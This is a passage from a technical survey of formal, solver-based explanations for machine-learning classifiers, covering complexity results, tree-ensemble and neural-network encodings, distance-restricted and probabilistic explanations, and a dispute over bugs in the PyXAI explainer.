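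The list of explanations can be exponentially long, so no algorithm can always complete it quickly. But Marques-Silva notes that a program can list all contrastive explanations for decision trees in polynomial time, and can list abductive explanations for naive Bayes models with only polynomial delay between one and the next. If a program stops early, the explanations it has found are still correct.

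### Compiling the classifier first

*Knowledge compilation*, the approach Shih and colleagues took in 2018, converts the classifier once into a form that makes every query easy, instead of sending each query to a solver. A decision diagram for admissions needs only five tests. It tests W, then G on either branch, and admits the applicant if both are 1 and rejects them if both are 0. If only one is 1, either branch leads to a shared pair of tests, which admits the applicant if F and E are both 1.

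To check whether {W, E} suffices, a program follows only the branches W = 1 and E = 1, but both branches of G and F. It reaches a "no" when G and F are 0, so the set does not suffice. This check takes time at most proportional to the size of the diagram.

A more compact alternative is a *d-DNNF circuit*, which combines features with "and", "or" and "not" under two restrictions. The inputs to an "or" can never be true together, and the inputs to an "and" share no features. These restrictions let a program count admissions by adding and multiplying. For example, W ∧ G covers four admitted applicants, ¬W ∧ F ∧ E ∧ G covers one, and W ∧ ¬G ∧ F ∧ E covers one, for a total of six. With W and E fixed at 1, the counts are 2, 0 and 1, so only three of the four possible applicants get in and {W, E} again does not suffice.

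Compilation is worthwhile if many people will query the same model and the compiled form is small. In the worst case, the compiled form grows exponentially, and the program may run out of memory before it answers any queries. A solver's encoding is usually much smaller, but each query may be hard to solve.

### How hard the problem is for each kind of model

Complexity theory sorts these problems by worst-case difficulty. The relevant classes are:

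- **P**: an algorithm can answer the question in polynomial time.
- **NP**: every "yes" has evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. "Can the decision change if these features are free?" is in NP, because running the model on a counterexample confirms it.
- **coNP**: every "no" has such evidence. "Do these features suffice?" is in coNP, because a counterexample refutes it.
- **DP**: the question joins an NP question and a coNP question with "and". "Is this set an abductive explanation?" is in DP, because the set must suffice and each single deletion must allow a counterexample.
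- **Σ₂ᵖ**: the question has the form "is there a choice such that, for every input, something holds?" An example is "is there a sufficient set of at most k features?"

A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any problem complete for one of the last four classes.

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compare three kinds of model with yes-or-no features:

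| Model | Does this set suffice? | Is there a sufficient set of at most k features? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision tree | P | NP-complete |
| Perceptron (a weighted sum compared with a threshold) | P | P |
| Neural network with hidden layers | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

For a decision tree, a program can check sufficiency by testing whether the fixed values block the path to every leaf with a different class. Deletion then finds a minimal explanation in polynomial time. Finding a smallest explanation is still hard, because there are exponentially many sets to choose from and no general rule for choosing well.

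To check whether k features are enough to explain a perceptron's decision, we can rank the features by importance and test only the top k. The same method works for a naive Bayes model with yes-or-no features, since the logarithm of its odds is a weighted sum. In the admissions classifier, having a feature instead of lacking it multiplies the odds by about 260 for good grades, 216 for work experience, 9 for a first application and 4 for a passed exam. Good grades alone do not suffice, but good grades and work experience together do, so {W, G} is a smallest explanation.

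For a **monotone** classifier, the program can check sufficiency without a solver by setting every free feature to its worst value and running the model once, as in the deletion table above.

**Random forests** and **boosted trees** are harder, although each of their trees is easy on its own. Izza and colleagues prove that deciding whether a set is an abductive explanation is DP-complete for both. Their proof turns any formula made of brackets joined by "or" into a forest that decides by majority vote. Each of the n brackets becomes a small tree that votes yes when the bracket is true, and n − 1 extra trees always vote yes. The admissions formula has three brackets, so its forest has five trees, including two that always vote yes. One true bracket adds a third yes vote, which makes a majority. Checking explanations for forests is therefore at least as hard as checking prime implicants for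 such formulas, a problem already known to be DP-complete.

For a neural network, deletion still needs only one check per feature, but each check is coNP-complete. Because current networks are so large, these checks are the main practical obstacle.

These results all concern explanations of one decision. In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) ask whether a single set of features suffices for every input when those features are fixed at that input's values. In the admissions example, only the full set of four does, because for each feature there is some applicant whose decision would change if that feature alone changed. They prove that checking whether a set suffices for every input is coNP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in coNP), even for perceptrons. A linear model can therefore be hard to explain as a whole even when its individual decisions are easy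 to explain.

A *probabilistic* explanation, which Marques-Silva traces to a 2021 paper by Wäldchen and colleagues, allows exceptions and only has to give the same decision with at least a stated probability. Fixing more features can lower that probability. If all applicants are equally likely, 62.5% of those with good grades get in, but only 50% of those with good grades and a failed exam do. At a threshold of 60%, {G} qualifies and {E, G} does not. Deletion relies on an explanation staying valid when features are added, so it no longer guarantees a minimal result.

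### The tree ensembles that solvers can explain

Izza and colleagues measured running times on a dual-core laptop, using 31 public datasets with 4 to 64 features and 2 to 11 classes. Their majority-vote forests had 100 trees each, and their boosted models had 50 trees per class. No tree was more than six levels deep.

For the majority-vote forests, computing an abductive explanation took less than a second on average on all but three datasets. For boosted trees, a solver has to compare total scores, so Izza and colleagues used MaxSAT, a variant of SAT that finds the assignment with the highest total weight. The solver maximises a rival class's lead over the predicted class, and if even the largest lead is negative, the fixed features guarantee the prediction. In one small model that identifies iris species, a flower with a petal length of 1.4 scores 0.72 for the species *setosa*. With only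 the petal length fixed, a rival can score at most 0.64, so that one feature explains the decision. On the full benchmark, MaxSAT took 3.2 seconds per explanation on average and 42 seconds at most. An older SMT encoding averaged 16.7 seconds and once took almost 25 minutes.

Explanations can be long. On a sonar dataset with 60 features, the average abductive explanation of a majority-vote forest had 36 features. Nobody is likely to take in a list that long, even if the proof is sound. Contrastive explanations were much shorter, averaging seven features on the same data. A smallest contrastive explanation is also easier to compute than a smallest abductive one, because the program only has to minimise the number of changed features subject to a different decision. Across the majority-vote forests, computing smallest contrastive explanations cut their average size from 3 features to 1.8 and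 raised the average time from 0.3 to 1.6 seconds.

Izza and colleagues also used their encoding to check whether two people who differ only in protected features, such as race, could get different decisions. The solver took less than half a second for each of four forests and found such pairs for three of them. One of the three, trained on promotion decisions, had 100% test accuracy. The pair can be any two points in the feature space, so this does not show that the forest has treated any real person differently.

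The main limit is tree depth, because the encoding grows exponentially with it. Izza and colleagues call the encoding intractable from a depth of about 8 to 10. They describe a depth of up to six as standard for most tree learners. Six is the default limit in XGBoost, the program they used to train their boosted trees, but random forests in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, have no default depth limit.

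Hu, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Efficient Explanations for Rule Ensembles*, tested larger models on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Each image has 784 pixels and nine rival classes, so deletion can require more than 7,000 solver calls. For boosted trees with about 10,000 to 15,000 distinct paths, MaxSAT took an average of 48 to 86 minutes per explanation. The averages for the two largest models are too low because they exclude images that reached the time limit, 8 out of 100 for one model and 13 out of 100 for the other.

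Hu and colleagues rounded the model's weights to one decimal place so that they could use a plain SAT solver instead. Average times for the boosted trees fell sharply, to between 39 seconds and 6 minutes, and test accuracy changed by at most 0.1 percentage points. However, the guarantee holds for the rounded model, which can disagree with the original on particular images even if their accuracy is the same. The fastest results, averaging 13 to 33 seconds, came from ensembles of separate rules with rounded weights, but rounding lowered their accuracy by 2.3 to 4.9 percentage points.

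### Query languages for explanations

Each kind of explanation so far has needed its own algorithm. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026), in *EXPLAINER*, propose a query language instead, much as a database user describes the wanted records and leaves the search to the system. The language works with *partial inputs*, in which some features are blank. With v for the input to explain, a minimal explanation of a "yes" decision is a partial input x that meets three conditions:

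- x agrees with v wherever x is not blank.
- AllPos(x) holds, meaning that every way of filling the blanks gives "yes".
- AllPos fails for every partial input obtained by blanking more of x.

Arenas and colleagues prove that an earlier language, FOIL, has two defects. It cannot express "smallest abductive explanation", even for decision trees. Some of its queries are also extremely hard to evaluate on decision trees. For any number of alternations between "there is" and "for every", FOIL has a query as hard as questions with that many alternations, whereas Σ₂ᵖ questions have just one. *Explainer* adds a comparison of how many features two partial inputs specify, which makes "smallest" expressible, and it restricts how queries can combine conditions.

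Evaluating a given query takes a fixed number of SAT calls, however large the model is. A related language, Opt-FOIL, covers the task of finding an explanation, which takes a polynomial number of calls. Both results require AllPos and its counterpart for "no" to be checkable in polynomial time, as they are for decision trees and d-DNNF circuits. The sufficiency check is hard for random forests and neural networks, so the results apply to them only if they are compiled first.

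### Bugs in explainers

A proof can be wrong if the program that produces it has bugs. Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues (2024) present *PyXAI*, a Python library that explains decision trees, random forests and boosted trees. They call its explanations faithful because it reasons about the model itself. Huang, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva tested the library in *Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers* (November 2025) and reported that some explanations did not guarantee the decision and others included superfluous features.

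PyXAI's developers replied on their website in *About the paper "Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers"*. They admit one bug. The library applied the tie-break rule incorrectly when equal numbers of trees voted for each class, so some of its explanations were wrong. They have fixed the bug and think such cases are infrequent. They also say that the incorrect contrastive explanations in the paper's examples disappear when the library uses its *domain theory*, the constraints that link conditions on the same feature. Without these constraints, a solver can treat "age above 30" as true and "age above 5" as false.

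They attribute most of the supposedly superfluous features to a difference in definitions. Their example is a forest that approves a medication if the patient is over 5 and at most 30, or is over 5 and has not had a certain vaccine. For an unvaccinated patient aged 25, the critics' definition gives one explanation, "age = 25". PyXAI builds explanations from the forest's own conditions and gives two, "over 5 and at most 30" and "over 5 and unvaccinated". The critics consider the second redundant because the age alone suffices, but it also covers an unvaccinated patient of 40, to whom "age = 25" does not apply.

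The developers are right that a test should use the definition a program was written for, so the "redundant" results are weak evidence of bugs. The tie-break error is more serious because it broke the guarantee. Izza and colleagues, who include all four critics and build competing tools, still cited the bugs in 2026 as a reason to leave PyXAI out of their experiments, so their timings don't show whether PyXAI or their own software is faster.

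Users can check part of an explanation themselves. For each feature the program kept, there is a counterexample, and running the model on it confirms that the feature was needed. Sufficiency is harder to confirm because it means no counterexample exists. Some solvers output a proof of this, which a separate program can check. But if the encoding contains the wrong tie-break rule, the proof will pass the check even though the explanation is wrong.

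A stronger remedy is to prove the explainer itself correct. Marques-Silva cites work he published with Aurélie Hurault in 2023 on a certified explainer for monotone classifiers. Monotone classifiers are a convenient place to start because the explainer only has to run the model, so there is no encoding or solver to verify.

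## Explaining neural networks with solvers

The deletion method makes one sufficiency check per feature, and on a neural network each check can take exponential time. Researchers have made these checks practical either by giving the solver a simpler problem or by requiring the guarantee to hold for fewer inputs.

### From a ReLU unit to linear constraints

A unit in a neural network adds up its weighted inputs and a constant to get a number a, then applies a simple function to a. The most common function in this research is ReLU ("rectified linear unit"), which returns a if a is positive and 0 otherwise. A solver for linear constraints can handle the sum directly. ReLU consists of two straight lines that meet at 0, so one on/off variable is enough to select between them.

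Suppose a always lies between a lower bound L, which is negative, and an upper bound U, which is positive. Both follow from the ranges of the inputs. These constraints then force the output h to equal ReLU(a):

- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ a
- h ≤ U·z
- h ≤ a − L·(1 − z)

If z = 1, the two constraints containing a force h = a. If z = 0, then h must be 0, and since h ≥ a, a cannot be positive. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) uses this encoding. Ignatiev and colleagues (2018) used a variant that needs no bounds. It writes a as h − s, where h and s are nonnegative and z forces one of them to be 0.

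Most classifiers end by converting their outputs into probabilities. The encoding can skip this step because it never changes which output is largest. The on/off variables account for most of the solving time. Twenty units have more than a million on/off patterns. A good solver rules out many of them at once, but each additional unit can still double the solving time.

### A network with two hidden units

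Here is a small network with three inputs between 0 and 1:

> h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
>
> h2 = ReLU(x3 − x1)
>
> score = 2·h1 − h2 − 0.5

The class is positive if the score is above 0. For the input (1, 1, 0), h1 is 1 and h2 is 0, so the score is 1.5 and the class is positive.

The sum inside each unit ranges from −1 to 1. The constraints for h1 are therefore h1 ≥ 0, h1 ≥ x1 + x2 − 1, h1 ≤ z1 and h1 ≤ x1 + x2 − z1, and those for h2 have the same form. To look for a counterexample, the program adds 2·h1 − h2 − 0.5 ≤ 0. Testing the features in the order 3, 1, 2 goes as follows:

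1. With only x3 free, h1 stays at 1 and h2 stays at 0, because x3 cannot exceed x1 = 1. There is no counterexample, so the program drops feature 3.
2. With x1 free as well, the solver can choose x1 = 0 and x3 = 1, which gives a score of −1.5. The program keeps feature 1.
3. With x1 back at 1 and x2 free, the solver can choose x2 = 0, which gives −0.5. The program keeps feature 2.

The abductive explanation is {1, 2}, and this input has no other.

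### Unrestricted explanations since 2018

The first experiments used networks not much larger than this one. Ignatiev and colleagues trained networks with a single hidden layer of 10, 15 or 20 units on tabular datasets with 9 to 32 features. A mixed-integer solver usually found an abductive explanation in under a second. The explanations contained 60.5% of the features on average, but on a credit dataset with 14 features, some decisions needed only one feature and others needed all 14. The smallest explanations contained 52.6% of the features on average, on the datasets where the computation finished in time. They took much longer to compute, and Ignatiev and colleagues doubted that the small reduction in size was worth the extra time.

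Ignatiev and colleagues also explained how four neural networks classified a voting record that Shih and colleagues had used with a naive Bayes classifier. The explanation for the naive Bayes classifier needed nine of the 16 votes, while those for the networks, trained on the same data, needed only three to five. Ignatiev and colleagues suggest that neural networks may generalize better, but the comparison shows only that fewer votes were enough to settle these networks' decisions, which could be a strength or a weakness. All four networks' explanations differed, because random differences in training had produced different functions.

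Images were harder to explain. The MNIST networks had 15 or 20 hidden units and distinguished only two digits, such as 1 and 3. An explanation took 53 seconds on average to compute and contained about 64% of the 784 pixels. No SMT solver produced an explanation within an hour, and no method found a smallest explanation.

The program tested pixels from the top left corner to the bottom right, so it freed the top of the image and kept the bottom. Ignatiev and colleagues remark that such a result is logically correct but may give users no reasonable hint of why the image got its class. Testing the pixels farthest from the center first, or the dark ones first, gave pictures that were easier to read, but the explanations for a 1 still did not follow the digit's shape. A 1 often fits inside a 3, so the explanation has to include blank pixels where a 3 would have ink.

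In 2026, Marques-Silva wrote that there had been "no observable improvements since then" in computing unrestricted explanations for neural networks. This is roughly true of the size of network that can be explained, but Gomes and colleagues cut the computing time by up to 89% with *bound propagation*, which passes intervals through the network instead of single numbers. If the lowest possible output for the predicted class is above the highest possible output for every other class, the program can drop the feature being tested without calling the solver.

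Their example has two hidden units, ReLU(x1 + x2) and ReLU(x1 − x2). One class output is the sum of the two units and the other is their difference. For the input (0.7, 0.2), the program lets x2 range from 0.2 to 0.5. The units then lie in [0.9, 1.2] and [0.2, 0.5], so the sum lies in [1.1, 1.7] and the difference in [0.4, 1.0]. Since 1.1 is greater than 1.0, the predicted class cannot change, and the explanation can omit feature 2. The interval for the sum is wider than necessary. The sum is always 1.4, because raising x2 increases one unit by exactly as much as it decreases the other, but interval arithmetic treats the two units as independent.

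Intervals that are too wide to answer the question still make the solver's problem smaller. A unit whose sum cannot be negative reduces to h = a, and one whose sum cannot be positive reduces to h = 0, so neither needs an on/off variable. In most of the networks tested, this removed more than half of the variables.

The networks had three to eight layers with 3 to 16 units each. For the deepest MNIST network, with six layers of eight units, the time for 20 images fell from 153 minutes to 42, or about two minutes per image. The solver accounted for only 0.13 seconds of that, and almost all the rest went into propagating bounds and rewriting constraints. On a shallower MNIST network, this overhead outweighed the savings, and the total rose from 24 minutes to 41. The explanations are the same as with the 2018 method, so they are no easier to read.

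### Guarantees within a distance

Most recent work on neural networks asks for less. A *distance-restricted explanation* is a minimal set X of features such that

> for every input x within distance ε of v: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then κ(x) = κ(v).

The distance is usually the largest change in any single feature. With ε = 0.2, all features outside X can change by up to 0.2 at once, as long as each stays within its domain.

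This definition connects explanation to *adversarial examples*, which are slightly altered inputs that a network classifies differently. A network is *locally robust* at an input if there are no adversarial examples within distance ε. A set X suffices exactly when no adversarial example within this distance leaves the features in X unchanged. Checking sufficiency therefore means checking robustness to changes in the other features, and researchers have built many specialized programs, called verifiers, to check robustness.

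The table shows the lowest possible score at each step for the network with two hidden units. The input is again (1, 1, 0), and the order is 3, 1, 2.

| Feature tested | No limit | Change of at most 0.6 | Change of at most 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1.5, drop | 1.5, drop | 1.5, drop |
| 1 | −1.5, keep | 0.1, drop | 1.1, drop |
| 2 | −0.5, keep | −0.7, keep | 0.7, drop |
| Explanation | {1, 2} | {2} | empty set |

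At 0.6, testing feature 2 before feature 1 would give {1} instead. Either feature can vary alone, but not both together, since x1 = x2 = 0.4 turns h1 off.

Increasing the distance can make a feature relevant and then irrelevant again. At 0.7 the explanations are {1} and {2, 3}, so feature 3 is relevant, but it is irrelevant at 0.6 and with no limit. At 0.7, x1 can fall to 0.3, which leaves the score just above 0 as long as h2 stays off, and fixing x3 at 0 keeps h2 off. With no limit, x1 can fall to 0, and fixing x3 no longer helps.

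An empty explanation means that no combination of changes within the distance can alter the decision. This guarantee is useful, for instance against sensor noise, but it says almost nothing about why the network made the decision. A robust network gives the same empty set for a clear 3 and a clear 8, so the user doesn't learn what distinguishes them. Features can still matter beyond that distance. In the example, features 1 and 2 are both necessary once the limit is removed. A better report would include the distance at which the empty set stops being enough, which is 0.375 here, and an explanation for some larger distance.

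Reported sizes are hard to interpret for the same reason. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, varied the distance for one MNIST network. Explanations averaged 59 pixels at a distance of 0.007, 153 at 0.010 and 219 at 0.012. A small explanation may therefore result from a small distance rather than a simple decision.

### VeriX and faster verifiers

VeriX (Wu and colleagues, 2023) applies deletion using the Marabou verifier instead of a general solver. It first tests the pixels to which the output is least sensitive, because these are the most likely to be free. In Bassan and colleagues' MNIST experiments, this order gave explanations of 153 pixels on average, against 231 when pixels were tested row by row. Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues report in *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification* that VeriX's explanations contained fewer pixels than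 those of SHAP and Anchors but took much longer to compute.

A successor, VeriX+, tries to free many pixels in one query and splits the group in half if that fails. It must test the pixels as a group because features that can be freed individually can't always be freed together, as with features 1 and 2 above.

*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh et al., 2026) frees groups of features with a calculation instead of a search. The method bounds the network's output with a linear function and uses it to calculate how much each feature could lower the predicted class's lead. In the example at a distance of 0.2, h1 is always on and h2 always off, so the score is exactly 2·x1 + 2·x2 − 2.5. Freeing feature 1 or feature 2 lowers the score by at most 0.4, and freeing feature 3 doesn't change it. The total possible drop of 0.8 is less than the starting score of 1.5, so all three features can be freed at once.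 The resulting explanation is always sufficient but may not be minimal. If a unit can switch between on and off, the linear bounds overestimate the drop in score, and the method may keep features that a precise check would free.

On a convolutional network for traffic signs, the method took 7.4 seconds and left 322 pixels on average, while VeriX+ took 185 seconds and left 338. Adding a final exact search, which guarantees that no pixel is superfluous, raised the method's time to 138 seconds. On a fully connected network for the same signs, the method was also faster than VeriX+, but its explanations were longer, with 333 pixels against 313. Boumazouza and colleagues averaged only over images where the network was not robust, so their figures exclude empty explanations.

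### Shrinking the network first

Bassan and colleagues simplify the network itself by merging units that behave similarly and replacing each merged unit's contribution with an interval that contains every value it could take. The smaller network therefore outputs ranges that always contain the original network's output. Any set of features that suffices for the smaller network also suffices for the original.

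The converse fails, because the ranges may overlap even when the true outputs do not. When a check fails on the small network, the program runs the counterexample through the original network. If the class changes there too, the feature must stay in the explanation. If not, the program restores some of the merged units and tries again. It starts with 10% of the units and adds 10% at a time, up to the full network.

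The MNIST network had seven layers of 200 units. With merging, the average time per explanation fell from 208 seconds to 122 on this network, and from six and a half hours to just under three on a traffic-sign network. With a 100-second limit on MNIST, explanations averaged 204 pixels with merging and 409 without.

The distances were only 0.01 for MNIST and traffic signs, and 0.001 for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small color photographs. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, two different 8-bit images differ by at least 0.0039 in at least one pixel. The CIFAR-10 guarantee would then cover no 8-bit image other than the original.

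Bassan and colleagues also checked whether the sets that Anchors returned were sufficient within the same distances. Only 25% of the sets were sufficient on MNIST and 3% on CIFAR-10, but Anchors took about a second or less per image. Anchors doesn't guarantee sufficiency for every input, so these results show what the extra computing time achieves, not that Anchors fails at its own task.

### One proof instead of hundreds

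Space explanations avoid testing features one at a time. The solver proves once that the input cannot have a different class, and an interpolation procedure extracts from that proof a more general condition that still guarantees the class. For the small network with two hidden units, one such condition is

> x1 + x2 > 1.5.

The score stays above 0 even in the worst case under this condition, where x2 and x3 are both 1 and x1 is just above 0.5. The condition covers an eighth of all possible inputs. The explanation {1, 2} covers only inputs where x1 and x2 are both exactly 1, and no distance-restricted explanation could express the trade-off between x1 and x2.

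Labbaf and colleagues compared the running times of space explanations and VeriX on MNIST images of increasing size. VeriX slowed down sharply because it makes one query per pixel, while the time for a space explanation stayed fairly stable. Adding layers slowed space explanations more than it slowed VeriX. Labbaf and colleagues attribute this slowdown to their general-purpose solver, which has no optimizations for neural networks.

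Kolárik and colleagues use small networks, with one hidden layer of 50 units for heart-attack risk and one of 200 units for MNIST. A formula over hundreds of pixels is hard to read, so they display the point nearest to the original image that still satisfies it. The picture shows how much each pixel's value can change, but it is only one point in the region that the formula describes.

### The largest networks so far

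*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) reports that earlier methods could compute provably minimal explanations only for networks with 20 to 60 ReLU units. On larger networks, the verifier runs out of time on many queries, and the method usually keeps the feature being tested. The resulting explanation is still sufficient, but it may contain many features that the method would have dropped if the verifier had had more time.

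The largest network has seven layers, about 230,000 ReLU units and 17.2 million parameters. With the usual method and a limit of 60 seconds per query, an MNIST explanation took about four hours and contained 452 of the 784 pixels. All 452 were included because their queries timed out, and the verifier found no counterexample for any of them.

De Palma and colleagues therefore record timeouts separately. If the verifier cannot decide about a feature, their program marks it as unknown and lets it vary in all later queries, which gives the verifier a larger set of inputs to search for counterexamples. The explanation then consists of the unknown features and the features for which the verifier found a counterexample. On the same network, the average time fell to 74 minutes. The explanations had 457 pixels, of which 249 were unknown and 207 had a counterexample.

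These 207 pixels are more informative than a list of timeouts, and in one published example they trace a change that would turn the digit into another. But a counterexample for one of these pixels may also depend on changes to the unknown pixels, so it doesn't prove that the explanation needs that pixel. The evidence is also thin, because the averages for the largest network come from three images per dataset. De Palma and colleagues took that network from earlier research, where it had been trained specifically to be easy to verify. A network of the same size with ordinary training would probably be harder to verify.

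The table compares results on MNIST. The times are only roughly comparable because the hardware ranges from a laptop in 2018 to a graphics processor for the largest network.

| Source | Network | Largest change allowed | Average time | Average size (of 784 pixels) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignatiev and colleagues, 2018 | 15 or 20 units, two digits | no limit | 53 seconds | 501 |
| Gomes and colleagues | 6 layers of 8 units | no limit | 2 minutes | not reported |
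| Bassan and colleagues | 7 layers of 200 units | 0.01 | 95 seconds | 153 |
| Boumazouza and colleagues, with exact search | convolutional | 0.05 | 34 seconds | 114 |
| De Palma and colleagues | about 230,000 units | 0.25 | 74 minutes | 457 |

The number of units grew more than ten-thousandfold from the first row to the last. Much of that growth depended on giving up the guarantee for all inputs, and the explanations in the last row are not provably minimal either.

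Boumazouza and colleagues also explain a residual network, in which some connections skip layers, on CIFAR-10. They believe these are the first formal explanations for such a complex architecture. The explanations are sufficient, but minimal only relative to the linear bounds, which become less accurate as networks get deeper.

Bassan and colleagues report one small experiment on language, using a classifier for the safety of medical text from the only language dataset in the annual competition for neural network verifiers. An explanation took 0.66 seconds to compute and contained about seven features. The small changes apply to an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the whole sentence, rather than to its words. The explanation is therefore a set of coordinates with no readable meaning and can't show which words determined the decision.

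The largest network in the table has 17.2 million parameters and sorts small images into ten classes. Current large language models have billions of parameters, and the biggest have hundreds of billions or more. The exact encoding relies on weighted sums and ReLU units, but a language model also multiplies activations by one another, which linear constraints can only approximate. Language models also produce long texts, so someone would first have to define which changes in the output count as a different decision.

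The methods are much closer to practical use for small networks with a narrow task. The Taxinet benchmark comes from a system that guides an aircraft on the ground using images from a camera on its right wing. The network outputs a number instead of a class, so an explanation must guarantee that this number stays within a set margin. Bassan and colleagues computed such explanations in 36 seconds on average, compared with the 8,815 seconds Wu and colleagues reported for VeriX on the same architecture. Each explanation contained about 700 pixels. An engineer could use them to check whether the output depends on the runway or on something irrelevant, but only for changes to the image within the distance the verifier covered.

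## Which inputs an explanation must hold for

Limiting changes to a small distance, as researchers do for neural networks, is one of several ways to restrict which inputs an explanation must hold for. The basic definition requires the decision to stay the same for every combination of values of the free features, including combinations that no real person could have. This makes explanations long. Marques-Silva writes that they often exceed what people can keep in mind, and *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) reports the common criticism that they can be too large to be informative. Requiring an explanation to hold for fewer inputs can shorten it, but also changes what it guarantees.

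### Ruling out impossible inputs

Suppose a classifier gives a discount to customers who are retired and over 50. For a retired customer aged 70, the abductive explanation is {retired, over 50}. Being retired is not enough on its own, because the solver can return a retired customer aged 30 as a counterexample. If we add the constraint that everyone who is retired is over 50, the solver can no longer return that customer, and {retired} is enough.

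In general, with φ for the constraints, a set X suffices under φ if

> for every input x that satisfies φ: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then κ(x) = c.

The solver receives φ as one more formula, so the usual algorithms still work. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2022) proves that every ordinary abductive explanation contains one that is valid under the constraints. Conversely, every contrastive explanation under the constraints contains an ordinary one. If the discount depended only on being over 50, {over 50} would ordinarily be a contrastive explanation. Under the constraint, a retired customer cannot become younger than 50 without also ceasing to be retired, so the contrastive explanation grows to {over 50, retired}.

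In the same example, {retired} is now an abductive explanation of the decision, even though the classifier never uses retirement. {retired} does guarantee the discount, but an auditor would be wrong to take it as evidence that the classifier uses retirement.

Yu and colleagues mine constraints from the training data. Their program removes the class column, treats one feature value as a class, and uses a MaxSAT solver to list the irreducible if-then rules that predict that value without exception. A typical rule is "If relationship is husband, then status is married." The program repeats this for the other feature values. On 62 versions of 24 public datasets, it found an average of 1,964 rules per dataset when limited to rules of size five, and the rules were about 99% accurate on test data.

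The effect on length was large in some cases. For a decision list (a sequence of if-then rules) that predicts income, the smallest abductive explanations shrank from 7.46 features to 3.65 on average, while the smallest contrastive ones grew from 1.00 to 1.60. For boosted trees on a lending dataset, the abductive explanations shrank only slightly, from 1.99 features to 1.80, but the contrastive ones doubled in length. The longer contrastive explanations are more useful because the short ones often relied on a person who could not exist.

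Even if each of 2,000 rules holds for 99% of new inputs, a new input breaks 20 of them on average. In one of Yu and colleagues' illustrations, the rule that a man outside a family is separated fits the six sample records but fails for a bachelor. An explanation usually depends on only some of the rules, however, and Yu and colleagues can list a minimal set that it needs, so a person who knows the domain can check them.

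Constraints also raise the share of heuristic explanations that count as sufficient. For Anchors explanations of boosted trees, that share went from 14% without constraints to 73% with them. Many of the apparent errors therefore involved combinations of values that the mined rules exclude.

### Allowing a share of exceptions

For a probabilistic explanation with a threshold δ, such as 95%, a set X qualifies if

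> the probability that κ(x) = c, given that xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, is at least δ.

The probability depends on how the inputs are distributed. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (Izza, Huang and colleagues, 2022) treats all points of the feature space as equally likely, so the probability is a share of points. In its example of a small decision tree, the ordinary explanation has two features. Fixing only one of them leaves 16 points, of which 15 (93.75%) have the same class, so one feature is enough at a threshold of 93%.

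Because fixing another feature can lower the share, deletion can stop too early. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees*, illustrate this with a tree over three yes-or-no features. It outputs 1 unless exactly two of the features are 1. The middle column of the table shows the share for the input (1, 1, 1):

| Number of features fixed | Share with the same output as (1, 1, 1) | Average share over all eight inputs |
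| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 62.5% | 53.1% |
| 1 | 50% | 56.3% |
| 2 | 50% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 100% | 100% |

With a threshold of 62.5%, deletion starts from all three features. Removing any one of them lowers the share to 50%, so deletion stops and returns all three, although the empty set also meets the threshold. Arenas and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm always finds a minimal probabilistic explanation, even for decision trees. For ordinary explanations of decision trees, deletion always finds a minimal one in polynomial time.

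Monotone trees are an exception. For a "yes" decision, fixing a feature at 0 can only lower the share, and fixing it at 1 can only raise the share, so a program can drop the features fixed at 0 and then delete from the rest as usual.

Izza and colleagues accept a weaker result, a *locally minimal* explanation, from which no single feature can be removed. In their experiments with decision trees on seven datasets, at least 96% of these explanations were minimal anyway, and each took about 0.01 seconds or less to compute. For a spam filter, the average explanation shrank from 7.5 features to 3.8 at a threshold of 95% and to 2.4 at 90%, but for a classifier of printed letters it shrank only from 8.2 to 7.8 at 90%.

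Bassan and colleagues avoid the problem by explaining the whole classifier instead of one decision. They fix a set of features at each input's own values, compute the share for that input, and average over all inputs. This average rises steadily in the last column of the table. It can never fall, because fixing another feature splits the inputs into smaller groups, which on average agree at least as much on the class. Deletion therefore works again. If a fixed dataset supplies the distribution, deletion takes polynomial time for any model that runs in polynomial time, including a neural network. The result shows which features matter overall, but it gives no guarantee about any single decision.

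Izza and colleagues also ran Anchors, which estimates the probability from samples instead of counting, on the same decision trees with a threshold of 95%. When it sampled from the training data, its rules held for only 32% to 77% of the matching feature space, depending on the dataset. This comparison is unfair to Anchors because those samples represent realistic inputs, not the whole feature space. When it sampled uniformly, the average still reached 95% on only one of the seven datasets. For the spam filter, Anchors took 835 seconds per explanation and used 28 features, and its rules held for 65% of the matching points.

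The exact method works for fewer models, since a program must be able to count the model's matching points quickly. Its percentage may also mean little to a user if real inputs are far from uniformly distributed.

### Explanations from recorded data

A *sample-based explanation* only has to hold for the inputs in a dataset. A set X suffices if every input in the dataset that matches v on X has the same class as v. Checking this takes one pass through the dataset, with no encoding and no access to the model, so the method works for any model whose past decisions are available. Deletion still finds a minimal explanation. Finding a smallest one is hard, and Marques-Silva describes using SAT solvers for it.

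He also acknowledges that these explanations have drawbacks, and refers to axiomatic studies of explainers, the earliest by Leila Amgoud and Jonathan Ben-Naim in 2022. Such studies list properties that an explainer should have and work out which ones are compatible. Three reasonable properties are:

- Every recorded decision has an explanation.
- No explanation contains a feature that the records show to be superfluous.
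- No input matches explanations for two different classes.

Four applicants from the admissions example are enough to show that a sample-based explainer cannot always have all three:

| Recorded applicant | Decision |
| --- | --- |
| W and G only | admit |
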